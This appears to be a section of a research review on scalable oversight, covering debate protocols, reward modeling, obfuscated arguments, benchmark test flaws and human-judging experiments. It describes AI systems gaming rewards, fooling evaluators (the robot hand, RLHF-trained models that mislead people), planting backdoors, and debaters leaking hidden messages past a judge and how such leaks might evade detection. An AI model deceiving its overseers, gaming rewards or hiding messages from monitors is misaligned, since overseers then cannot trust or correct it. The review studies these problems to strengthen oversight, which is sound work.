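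The two sides also disagreed about how common unconfirmable flaws are. The optimist asked for an example of a vulnerability that is hard to recognise even after someone has pointed it out. The sceptic replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. The sceptic added that jury trials are notoriously unreliable, which suggests that a lawyer can point out a real problem in the other side's case without convincing ordinary people. Another commenter doubted this inference, since jurors may also misunderstand or ignore the criteria they are supposed to apply.

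The optimist proposed testing this by looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and by working in areas where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if Alice claims to have found a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by attacking the system. The optimist had also looked at entries from a contest for code with hidden malicious behaviour, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. This is mild evidence for the optimist's view, but people wrote those entries, and a somewhat superhuman AI might write tricks that are harder to recognise.

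One reader suggested separating the claim that doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one from the claim that spotting a noteworthy example is harder than confirming that it is noteworthy. Both are probably true. Because of the second, critics and debate opponents can help by pointing out examples, but because of the first, it proves little when they raise no objection.

### Work that only looks good

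In section 4.3, on reward hacking, Leike and colleagues discuss work that only looks good. They define reward hacking as exploiting loopholes to get more reward than the user intended. It includes both reward gaming and reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. For example, Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory use this to raise its own score.

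Leike and colleagues think reward gaming can in principle be solved by improving the reward model. They suggest continuing to collect user feedback and training other agents to search for weaknesses in the reward model. The user would review what these agents find, and the results would be added to the training data. They warn that this might require more data than developers can afford.

All of these remedies assume that users recognise an exploit when they see it. People could do so in the Atari game Hero, but the reward model failed to learn their judgments. With the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, the evaluators themselves were fooled, and a better reward model would have predicted their mistaken approval more accurately. The hand is therefore a counterexample to the premise that people can judge outcomes. The section on reward hacking does not distinguish this failure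 from the one in Hero.

Irving and colleagues address the same problem in section 5.10, under a heading that includes the words "sounds dangerous!" about training superhuman AI to be convincing. They reply that the opponent gains by exposing any deception, and that ordinary reinforcement learning agents can already learn to fool their reward functions. In section 5.8 they consider a very capable agent that manipulates the judge into doing something dangerous. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to achieve this, so they would keep statements short and give the opponent a chance to warn the judge. This is better than asking the judge to be careful, but it depends on the opponent noticing the manipulation in time.

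Leike was more explicit in a 2022 essay. He called adversarial inputs an "important caveat", because something designed to fool an evaluator may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work, though perhaps still easier to evaluate than to generate. For example, even Go programs that play far better than any person have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. His other example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody can trigger later. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant one in an AI model. A reviewer who doesn't know this could read the training code and miss an important flaw.

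*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a similar problem with automatic checks on coding agents. It argues that reliably verifying what these agents produce has become harder than generating it, that any verifier developers can build only approximates what people want, and that training widens that gap.

### Judging before there is an outcome

Assumption 2 concerns the evaluation of outcomes, but some outcomes are so bad that nobody should let them happen in order to evaluate them. Leike and colleagues discuss these in section 4.4. A personal assistant might send an email that it should never have written, and a cooking robot might use poisonous ingredients. The agent has to learn to avoid such outcomes without ever causing them.

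The paper offers three ways to do this. Users could give feedback on hypothetical scenarios (section 5.2). The researchers think descriptions in natural language may be more practical for this than simulated videos, which might leave out important details or be incomprehensible. Users could also teach the agent which actions to block (section 5.7), although they would have to understand which actions can lead to disaster. Finally, developers could split the agent into a part that writes a plan and a part that carries it out, so that the user can approve the plan before it is carried out (section 6). The plan might be anything from a research proposal to a recipe.

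All three ask the user to judge something other than an outcome, which may be harder. Tasting a dish is easier than cooking it, but spotting a poisonous mushroom in a list of ingredients requires knowing about mushrooms. Assumption 2 could therefore be true for outcomes but false for these three. Leike and colleagues do not connect this difficulty with the assumption, but they do say that users might need help from other agents to decide which actions to block.

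In his 2022 essay, Leike says it is an important open question how much easier evaluation is than generation without feedback from the real world. He asks whether checking code is still easier than writing it if the reviewer doesn't run it. Running it might be unsafe, because the code could contain a trojan (a harmful function hidden in a useful program) or break out of its isolated environment. Leike thinks that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He refers to Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property.

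The ban on running code also rules out the optimist's best test in the discussion of Wentworth's post, in which Alice attacks the system to prove her point. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but which a user can check quickly. That check requires running the website's code, and it would show whether the site works, not whether it is secure.

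Debate doesn't require the judge to see an action's outcome, since the agents can argue about the action before anyone takes it. Irving and colleagues say in section 2.3 that an opponent could even warn the judge about a harmful answer while most of that answer stays hidden. They add that this depends on their safety claims being true. If those claims are false, an agent could persuade the judge to accept code that nobody has risked running.

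### Tests that are as hard to write as the work

People often use a test to judge work instead of judging it themselves. For example, a company may accept a program if it passes automatic checks. Writing those checks can be as hard as writing the program, because whoever writes them has to anticipate every correct and incorrect solution.

In the reward modeling paper, Leike and colleagues start from this difficulty and propose learning what users want from their feedback, which relies on Assumption 1, not Assumption 2. They add in section 6 that even a formal proof of correctness is useful only to the extent that its specification (the precise statement of what the system should do) is accurate. Irving and colleagues say in section 5.3 that their complexity results may not carry over if people cannot formalise their criteria for judgment. Neither paper discusses how often experts get written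 tests wrong.

The history of SWE-bench Verified suggests that the premise may fail on some programming tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the benchmark as 500 human-checked programming problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI model has to write code that resolves a reported issue, and automatic tests determine whether it succeeded. OpenAI created the Verified version to fix faults in an earlier benchmark that made some of its tasks impossible.

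In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 percent (about 82) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might require specific wording that wasn't in the problem description. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent over the preceding six months, which left about 95 problems unsolved. Flawed tests may explain a good part of those remaining failures.

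The 59.4 percent figure covers only the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones that models often failed, and a test that rejects correct solutions is one reason for a model to fail. The 82 problems alone make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, which people had already checked once. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

SWE-bench Pro, a successor, also had problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of the benchmark because many of its tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis had already dropped it from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The benchmark could therefore reject correct solutions and accept copied ones.

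These audits do not refute Assumption 2. The auditors could recognise a correct solution that a test had rejected, so people could judge the work when they looked closely. The experts had failed to write down their judgment in advance, in a form that a machine could apply to every solution. That failure matters for training because an agent needs far more verdicts than people have time to give. If the tests supply the reward, the agent will learn to satisfy their arbitrary requirements, and some of its good solutions will count as failures.

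The table lists the limits together with the sections of the two 2018 papers that discuss them.

| Kind of task | Why judging is hard | Stated in 2018? | Remedy offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | The answer contains nothing to examine | Yes (reward modeling, 1) | Ask for an explanation |
| Technical, high-dimensional or delayed outcomes | The user lacks knowledge, tools or time | Yes (reward modeling, 3.2) | Recursive reward modeling |
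| Evaluations with a missing aspect | Nobody judges the missing aspect | Yes (reward modeling, 3.2) | An agent that names omissions; feedback from real-world results |
| Questions on which the judge believes a falsehood | The judge rejects the premises of the refutation | Yes (debate, 5.1) | Select, train or combine judges; identify questions they judge badly |
| Unfamiliar concepts | The judge cannot follow the meaning | Yes (debate, 5.2 and 5.3) | Reduce the dispute to mechanical steps |
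| Informal reasoning and pooled evidence | No simple rule combines the parts | Yes (debate, 5.3) | Summarise the evidence and let the opponent challenge it |
| Random processes | Each step is plausible even if the whole is not | Yes (debate, 5.9) | A revealing statistic or a second sample; problem left open |
| Claims that no flaw exists | A failed search proves little | Not as a limit of either premise | An opponent or critic that looks for flaws |
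| Work optimised to look good | Training rewards hidden flaws | Apart from the premise (reward modeling, 4.3; debate, 5.10) | Continued feedback and adversarial training; an opponent |
| Work that is unsafe to try | The user must judge a plan, not an outcome | Apart from the premise (reward modeling, 4.4) | Hypothetical scenarios, blocked actions, approval of plans |
| Criteria as hard to write as the work | Nobody can foresee every good and bad solution | In part (reward modeling, 1 and 6; debate, 5.3) | Learn the criteria from feedback |
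| Signatures and hashed images | The maker has information that the judge lacks | No; Leike added them in 2022 | None |

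## Can an honest debater always expose a false argument?

The proposed remedy for several of these limits is an opponent who points out the flaw, but this works only if the opponent can find it. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both debaters know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution for it.

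### How the problem came up

Barnes and Christiano's team had been testing debate with people as debaters and judges, using physics problems that included one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. To find judges who could reason well but did not know the answers, the team accepted people who got five out of five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

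Dishonest debaters first caused trouble in simpler ways, by avoiding precise answers or by using an ambiguous phrase and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. The researchers responded by making debaters state definite claims and continue the debate on one of them. They also introduced cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of its opponent about an earlier statement. The copy has not seen what came later, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. People can't be copied, so in one version for human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

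These rules did not stop obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they studied. But they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the mistakes in these arguments, so it is unclear how hard the mistakes were to find.

### One false step in a thousand

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false. The argument needs every step, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Bob knows from other evidence that the answer is wrong, but neither debater knows which step is false. To both of them, each step looks 99.9 percent likely to be true. If Bob has to name the false step, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing correctly, and otherwise the judge will see him attack a true statement.

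Bob could say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a liar could say the same about an honest argument with 1,000 true steps. A judge who believes this objection will reject many long, correct arguments, but ignoring it means accepting Alice's. Checking a random sample of 100 steps doesn't help much, since it would include the false one only 10 percent of the time.

Alice can make such an argument without much work. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe from formal logic, where "if *A*, then *F*" is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. To defend a false statement *F*, Alice picks some statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

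1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is true, the second claim is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false. Alice can split each claim again in a similar way, using a new uncertain statement each time. This gives her four claims, exactly one of which is false. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. Questioning her won't reveal which one, because she doesn't know.

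The debater looks for a sub-claim that supports the answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say. The sub-claim should probably be true if the answer is right and have about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many such steps, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the answer.

This is a counterexample to the central claim of debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The prime-counting example in the original debate paper already had this imbalance, since making up a total is much easier than checking it. Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had raised the theoretical problem years earlier, and they added that people can often create such situations in ordinary debates. Self-play doesn't help, because it gives Bob an opponent of equal strength, and here neither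 debater can find the mistake.

### Could the judge recognise these arguments?

Honest arguments, like obfuscated ones, can be long and can be ruined by one mistake. One honest physics argument already had about 30 claims when the researchers had laid out less than half of its structure. The debaters' largest disagreement on any of the final claims was whether it was about 100 percent or 96 percent likely to be true. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

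Barnes and Christiano also give an example in which a judge might be able to tell a false argument from a sound one, even if the honest debater can't find the flaw. RSA-2048 is a very large number that nobody knows how to factor, although a quick test shows that it isn't prime. Alice, the dishonest debater, can argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. Bob, the honest debater, knows that one of these claims is false, but if he could always tell which, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this would defeat a real debate. Bob might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof that the test works, so failing to find a mistake in Alice's argument is much weaker evidence that it is sound than failing to find one in his.

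A reader of their post suggested that Bob should always respond by starting a debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. One of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that Bob might be unable to justify his suspicion. Bob may feel, from having solved many physics problems, that Alice's approach makes things messy, but a judge can't check that feeling.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a debater to find any flaw in it, or robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument. An expert can be justifiably 90 percent confident in an answer far more often than they can prove it to a layperson in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano expected debate between agents limited to polynomial time to reach only the complexity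 class MA instead of PSPACE. MA is similar to NP, except that the checker may make random choices and occasionally be wrong.

### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) deal with arguments small enough to write out in full. They require that the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and that the judge does much less work than the debaters. They model human judgment as a black box that takes a question and returns a person's answer without showing how the person reached it.

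The simplest version has three steps:

1. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong, or accepts the argument.
3. The judge checks only the step Bob named.

Alice can no longer hide a mistake by refusing to say what her claims rest on. Bob may have to go through all 1,000 steps, but he can check each one by predicting what a person would say about it. The judge still checks only one step. If Alice had written a legal contract, human raters would see the same small number of sentences however long the contract was.

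People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a result for judgments that vary at random. In their example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and her instructions tell her to leave out studies with clear flaws. She leaves one out and says that 75 percent of people would call it clearly flawed. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75 percent.

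The same method covers other random processes. Alice states the probability of each random event. Each debater then contributes a random number, and the two numbers combined determine the outcome, so neither debater can choose it alone. This deals with the liar who reports 100 heads in 100 coin tosses, a problem that Irving and colleagues had left open.

The result depends on small errors not adding up to a large one. Suppose the probability of every human judgment shifts by one percentage point. The proof requires that the probability of the final answer then change by less than some number *K* of percentage points. The number of judgments needed to settle a dispute grows with *K*² but does not otherwise depend on the length of the argument. If *K* grows with the length, as it can in the worst case, the advantage may disappear.

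A constant number of judgments can still be very large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million samples of human judgment to settle one dispute. The researchers were presumably studying how the number grows rather than trying to make it small, but nobody could run the protocol with people in this form.

The larger limitation is that Alice has to write out an argument that people could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even if an AI system can judge a short version of the argument, the version people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce. For example, if each step in the AI system's reasoning takes a million steps to explain to a person, an argument of 10,000 steps becomes one of ten billion. Debaters would then have to break the argument down and explore only part of it, which brings back the risk of obfuscated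 arguments.

### Why not use a single AI system?

Complexity theorists have shown that a polynomial-time judge can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single, very powerful prover that it does not trust, so a judge doesn't always need two debaters. If this worked for questions that depend on human judgment, we wouldn't need to worry about whether an honest opponent can expose a false argument.

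Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that this theorem is false in general if the computation can consult a black box. The known methods for checking a single prover this efficiently require a mathematically precise description of the task, such as code that checks solutions. Nobody has code that judges whether a study is clearly flawed. When two debaters compete, the judge only has to consult the black box about the step they disagree on.

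A result "relativises" if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same black box. Holland and colleagues cite a 2025 post by Irving and Marshall, *The need to relativise in debate*, for the requirement that oversight protocols relativise. A protocol that doesn't might work for mathematics or computer code, but it isn't guaranteed to work for questions that only people can answer. The requirement is a good reason to keep the opponent in the protocol, but it doesn't make the opponent better at finding mistakes.

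### Estimating instead of finding the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* considers the other kind of argument that Barnes and Christiano thought judges could trust, one that still holds if it contains a few mistakes. The argument may be too long to write out. Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, without finding the false step.

The debate goes as follows:

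1. Alice answers a yes/no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. Alice breaks her argument into a few subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. She breaks that subclaim down further, and they repeat the process until they reach something a person can judge.

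At the end, Alice's score depends on how far Bob's probability was from the human verdict. If Bob gave 70 percent to a claim that the human judges true, Alice gains 0.3 if she had said this was too low and loses 0.3 if she had said it was too high. Bob's score is the negative of hers. Alice can also gain points in earlier rounds if Bob's new probabilities don't fit the one he gave before and she predicted the direction of the error. Later rounds count for more, so Bob can't gain by lying early and correcting himself later.

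In the earlier argument with 1,000 steps, suppose for simplicity that Alice presents all the steps at once. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 99.9 percent chance of being true. Alice picks a step and bets that 99.9 percent is too low. She gains 0.001 if the step is true, which happens in 999 cases out of 1,000, and loses 0.999 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Betting that 99.9 percent is too high doesn't help her either. Bob can therefore defeat the obfuscated argument without knowing which step is false.

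In general, the paper proves that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power whose probabilities she can hardly distinguish from the truth. The proof starts with a Bob who considers every combination equally likely, corrects him whenever Alice could exploit an error, and shows that he needs only a limited number of corrections. Developers can't carry out this procedure because each correction requires the true answers, so training would have to find such a Bob in some other way.

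The bound on the computing power Bob needs also grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round. Ten rounds of two subclaims each would therefore be far more practical than one round of 1,000.

### Which honest arguments survive?

Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. Suppose all 1,000 of Alice's steps are true, but Bob says that one of them is false and that each has a 99.9 percent chance of being true. Alice can show that any one step is true, but she gains only 0.001. She can't show that all of them are true without going through the whole argument.

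The paper therefore requires honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, then a *ρ*-stable argument satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion is wrong}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

no matter how the errors are related to each other. A smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

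In the example with 1,000 steps, *ρ* is 1,000. If one randomly chosen step is wrong, each step has a 0.1 percent chance of being the wrong one, but the conclusion always fails. If Alice instead claims that most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 of them do, ten of those 40 would have to be wrong before she lost her majority. If the ten are picked at random, each of the 40 has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 4. An argument that combines many separate pieces of evidence can therefore be much more stable than one that depends on every step.

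The paper proves two main results. If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, her average score is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

however well Bob plays, where *d* is the depth of the breakdown. If Alice sometimes gives wrong answers, a Bob with somewhat more computing power can limit her average score to about this amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best by being accurate.

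The second result doesn't require stability. If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true answer, she will lose even if both debaters know she is right. The protocol rejects some correct answers to avoid rewarding false ones. This is sensible when a false answer could be dangerous, but it means debate can't draw out everything an AI system knows.

Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, developers would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal. If Bob instead picked one of ten subclaims at random at each level, they would need about 100,000 debates to see him catch a single flaw. The advantage over random choice disappears when the argument is unstable.

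The definition of stability in the first version of the paper caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error and are now among the paper's authors. The July 2026 revision uses the definition given here.

It is still unclear which practical questions have stable arguments. Mathematical proofs are often unstable, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. The paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims formally, so that a computer can check them, and use debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. Many arguments contain both kinds of claim. For example, an engineer's argument that a bridge is safe may combine a hundred inspections with one calculation that would invalidate the whole argument if it were wrong.

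### How much must the judge read?

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study how much of a debate the judge has to look at. In their main method, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation. Bob gives the number of an operation she got wrong, and the judge looks up its two inputs and its result. With a million operations, Bob's number takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in total, including the inputs and result. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit.

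Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that whenever debate can settle a question efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input size. They say the judge needs to read only around 20 bits of a million-bit input, however complex the problem, but 20 is about the minimum for a question that depends on the whole input. By their formula, a computation with a trillion operations could require the judge to read 43 bits, which is still very few.

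The result covers only how much the judge has to read. Alice may have to write out far more than anyone could read, and Bob has to find the mistake in it. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find it. It is an open question whether judges could read so little if the debaters had limited computing power. The result supports the hope that debate can save people time, but it doesn't address obfuscated arguments.

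### A correct verdict can carry a hidden message

Even when the honest side wins, small inaccuracies in the probabilities it reports can convey unrelated information. Holland and colleagues measure how much a debater could convey this way under the doubly-efficient protocol for random processes.

In their model, Alice wants to communicate a single yes or no. She reports all her probabilities slightly too high to signal "yes" and slightly too low to signal "no". If the shift is small enough, Bob can't object, because the judge's sample of human opinions wouldn't show that Alice did anything wrong. With *K* = 1, the results cover shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points, which have almost no effect on her chance of winning.

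The information she reveals in each round grows with the square of the shift. With a shift of 0.04 percentage points, she would need millions of rounds to reveal much, so this method is not a serious concern in a short debate. Choosing between several correct answers can reveal more in a single step. In one of their examples, an algorithm has to find any marked entry in a list, and which one it finds is a clue to where most of the marked entries are.

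Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob object if Alice's reports lean in the same direction over many rounds. Examining a longer period lets him detect a smaller lean but gives the judge more to check. In their model, an honest Alice still wins at least 60 percent of the time, while an Alice whose reports lean detectably wins less than 1 percent of the time. The check detects only a consistent lean, so Alice could probably avoid it by making some reports too high and others too low, in a pattern that depends on her message.

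### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues sketched one for AI systems trained with debate. According to Holland and colleagues, such safety cases connect success in debate with honesty, under additional assumptions about training and deployment. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* notes that the sketch combines theoretical and empirical evidence and still has many gaps.

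The central claim of debate in 2018 was that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Later theory breaks this claim into more specific assumptions, which a safety case would have to support. The assumption about arguments is that the honest debater can either write out every step in a form people could check, or find a stable argument and answer all of its subclaims. Developers would need to know how often this is true of the questions they want to ask.

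The assumption about human judges is that they answer the final, narrow question correctly, or at least that their errors are random, so the results don't cover mistakes that most people share. In the caffeine review, suppose most raters wrongly believe that any study with fewer than 100 participants is clearly flawed. Alice can win by predicting this mistake, and Bob will lose if he tells the truth. The doubly-efficient and prover-estimator papers both leave systematic human error to future work.

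Training also has to produce debaters that play nearly as well as the theory requires. The prover-estimator paper recommends training Bob several times for each time Alice is trained, so that he learns to respond to her current strategy. If this works, developers could use Alice's average score to test whether she is accurate, because only an accurate Alice could reach a known threshold. But if Bob is poorly trained, an inaccurate Alice could also score well, so developers would need separate evidence that Bob is good enough.

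## Do people judge better with AI help?

Both 2018 proposals depend on people getting the final judgment right, whether they are judging the last disagreement in a debate or a helper's report. Researchers test this on tasks whose answers they know but the judges don't. They usually compare judges who get critiques or a debate with judges who get less help or none.

### Judges without help

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge a language model's work before and after the model was trained with rewards for winning approval. In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming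 task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly wrote simple tests.

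| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators had an error rate of 58.5 percent, which is worse than chance.

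The evaluators were as careful as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. But the trained models' outputs were harder to judge. The trained reading model invented or selected evidence that looked authoritative and kept its argument consistent, while the untrained one sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to follow, so they relied on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them.

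Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, doubt that normal training would have this effect. They found in the code that the model trained on the reading task saw only a small part of each passage during training. In about 86 to 88 percent of examples, that part lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward model saw none of the passage. A model in this position can't work out the right answer and isn't rewarded for being correct, so about all it can learn is to sound convincing.

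Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage and used a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, compared with staying near 50 in the original setup. When they shortened the passages again, the newer model learned little, but it did not gain reward while losing accuracy as the original model had, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. The code for the programming model also cut off about a third of its prompts, but they did not retrain that model or repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators also have limited information, but the original paper does not mention this.

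The study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces misleading models, but better evidence about how well people can detect them. Once a model has learned to win approval without being right, three minutes with a long passage is not enough for an evaluator to notice when it is wrong, and ten minutes with a program the evaluator can run is often not enough either.

### Critiques written by models

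In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), including Leike, tested whether a model's critiques can help people notice what they would otherwise miss. The critiques serve the same purpose as the helpers' reports in recursive reward modeling.

Researchers trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. In one example, a model summarised the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was actually a video game. Paid workers then had to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight model-written critiques that they could use, edit or ignore.

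Workers with AI help found about 50 percent more flaws. They found something to criticise in 78 percent of model-written summaries, compared with 54 percent for workers without help. Workers with help also rated the summaries lower, at 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

Workers who list more flaws with AI help might be accepting bad suggestions. To check this, the researchers asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. Workers found these flaws 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent of the time with help. The summaries' writers considered 73 percent of the unaided critiques valid and 71 percent of the aided ones, so the extra critiques were about as likely to be valid as the others.

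This supports the idea that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. But even with help, the workers missed more than half of the planted flaws, and the largest increase was in minor ones. The critique models learned by imitating human critiques. They weren't trained to win approval for their critiques, and the summarising model wasn't trained to get past them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the help would still work under such training.

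### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of a single model: generation (writing an answer), discrimination (telling whether an answer contains a flaw), and critique (stating the flaw in a way that a person can recognise as valid). They trained the model on all three tasks together so that anything it learned for one would be available for the others.

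Suppose a model writes 100 flawed summaries. It then labels 80 of them as flawed, but successfully explains the flaw to a person for only 50 of those. In the other 30 cases, the model has some information that the summary is bad, but the person doesn't benefit from it.

This gap between discrimination and critique matters because people can only act on flaws that someone explains to them. If training rewards answers that survive criticism, it will also reward those 30 summaries. The user could rely on the model's yes/no verdict instead, but yes/no answers are the stated exception to Assumption 2. Debate has the same limit, because an opponent who can tell an answer is wrong still has to convince the judge. Conversely, a model might write a convincing critique of an answer it has no reason to think is flawed.

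Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though people found those summaries harder to criticise. This was encouraging because a helper has to keep up with the system it helps to judge. But the researchers found no clear sign that the gap between discrimination and critique narrowed as models grew, and concluded that even large models may detect problems they leave out of their critiques. Current models are far better at explaining their answers than these models from 2022, but that alone doesn't close the gap, because they may also be better at noticing flaws.

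### Critics for code

OpenAI later tried the same approach on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used human feedback to train critic models to point out problems in model-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63 percent of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though most of that data wasn't code.

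The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. A contractor working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer imaginary ones. The contractor mainly helped by rejecting false alarms, a narrower kind of evaluation than judging the program. This works only if people can recognise false alarms, and McAleese and colleagues warn that imaginary bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

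### Debates about a hidden text

A critique gives only one side of an argument. Testing the central claim of debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, requires an honest and a dishonest debater who can respond to each other, and a judge who doesn't know the answer. If one side can't respond, the experiment mainly measures persuasion.

Many debate experiments use QuALITY, the set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used. Usually, the debaters can read the passage and the judge can't. The results have been mixed. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Parrish and colleagues held debates of one or two turns between people in 2022 and found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) reported that debate worked better than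 consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Kenton and colleagues note that this benefit appeared with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues had stronger language models debate in front of weaker judges. Debate helped the judges, and it helped more when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters. This makes more sense if the truth is easier to defend, since better debaters then gain more when they have the right answer. It would be surprising if persuasiveness were simply the ability to argue convincingly for any answer. The result therefore supports the central claim, at least where the evidence consists of quotations from a text.

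Another 2024 study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, included mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which the judge could see the whole problem. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) write in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that, without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly.

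Whether the judge can see the evidence is probably the most important difference between these experiments. When the text is hidden, a debater can help by quoting the right sentence, much as the MNIST agents did by revealing the right pixel. The judge may only lack a fact and doesn't have to follow difficult reasoning. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

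When the judge can see everything, the debaters can help only by reasoning better and explaining what they have noticed. This is closer to the situation debate is meant for, in which an AI system understands a problem better than the person supervising it. A hidden passage is still a fair model of some real cases, such as when an AI system has read 10,000 pages of company records that its user has no time to read.

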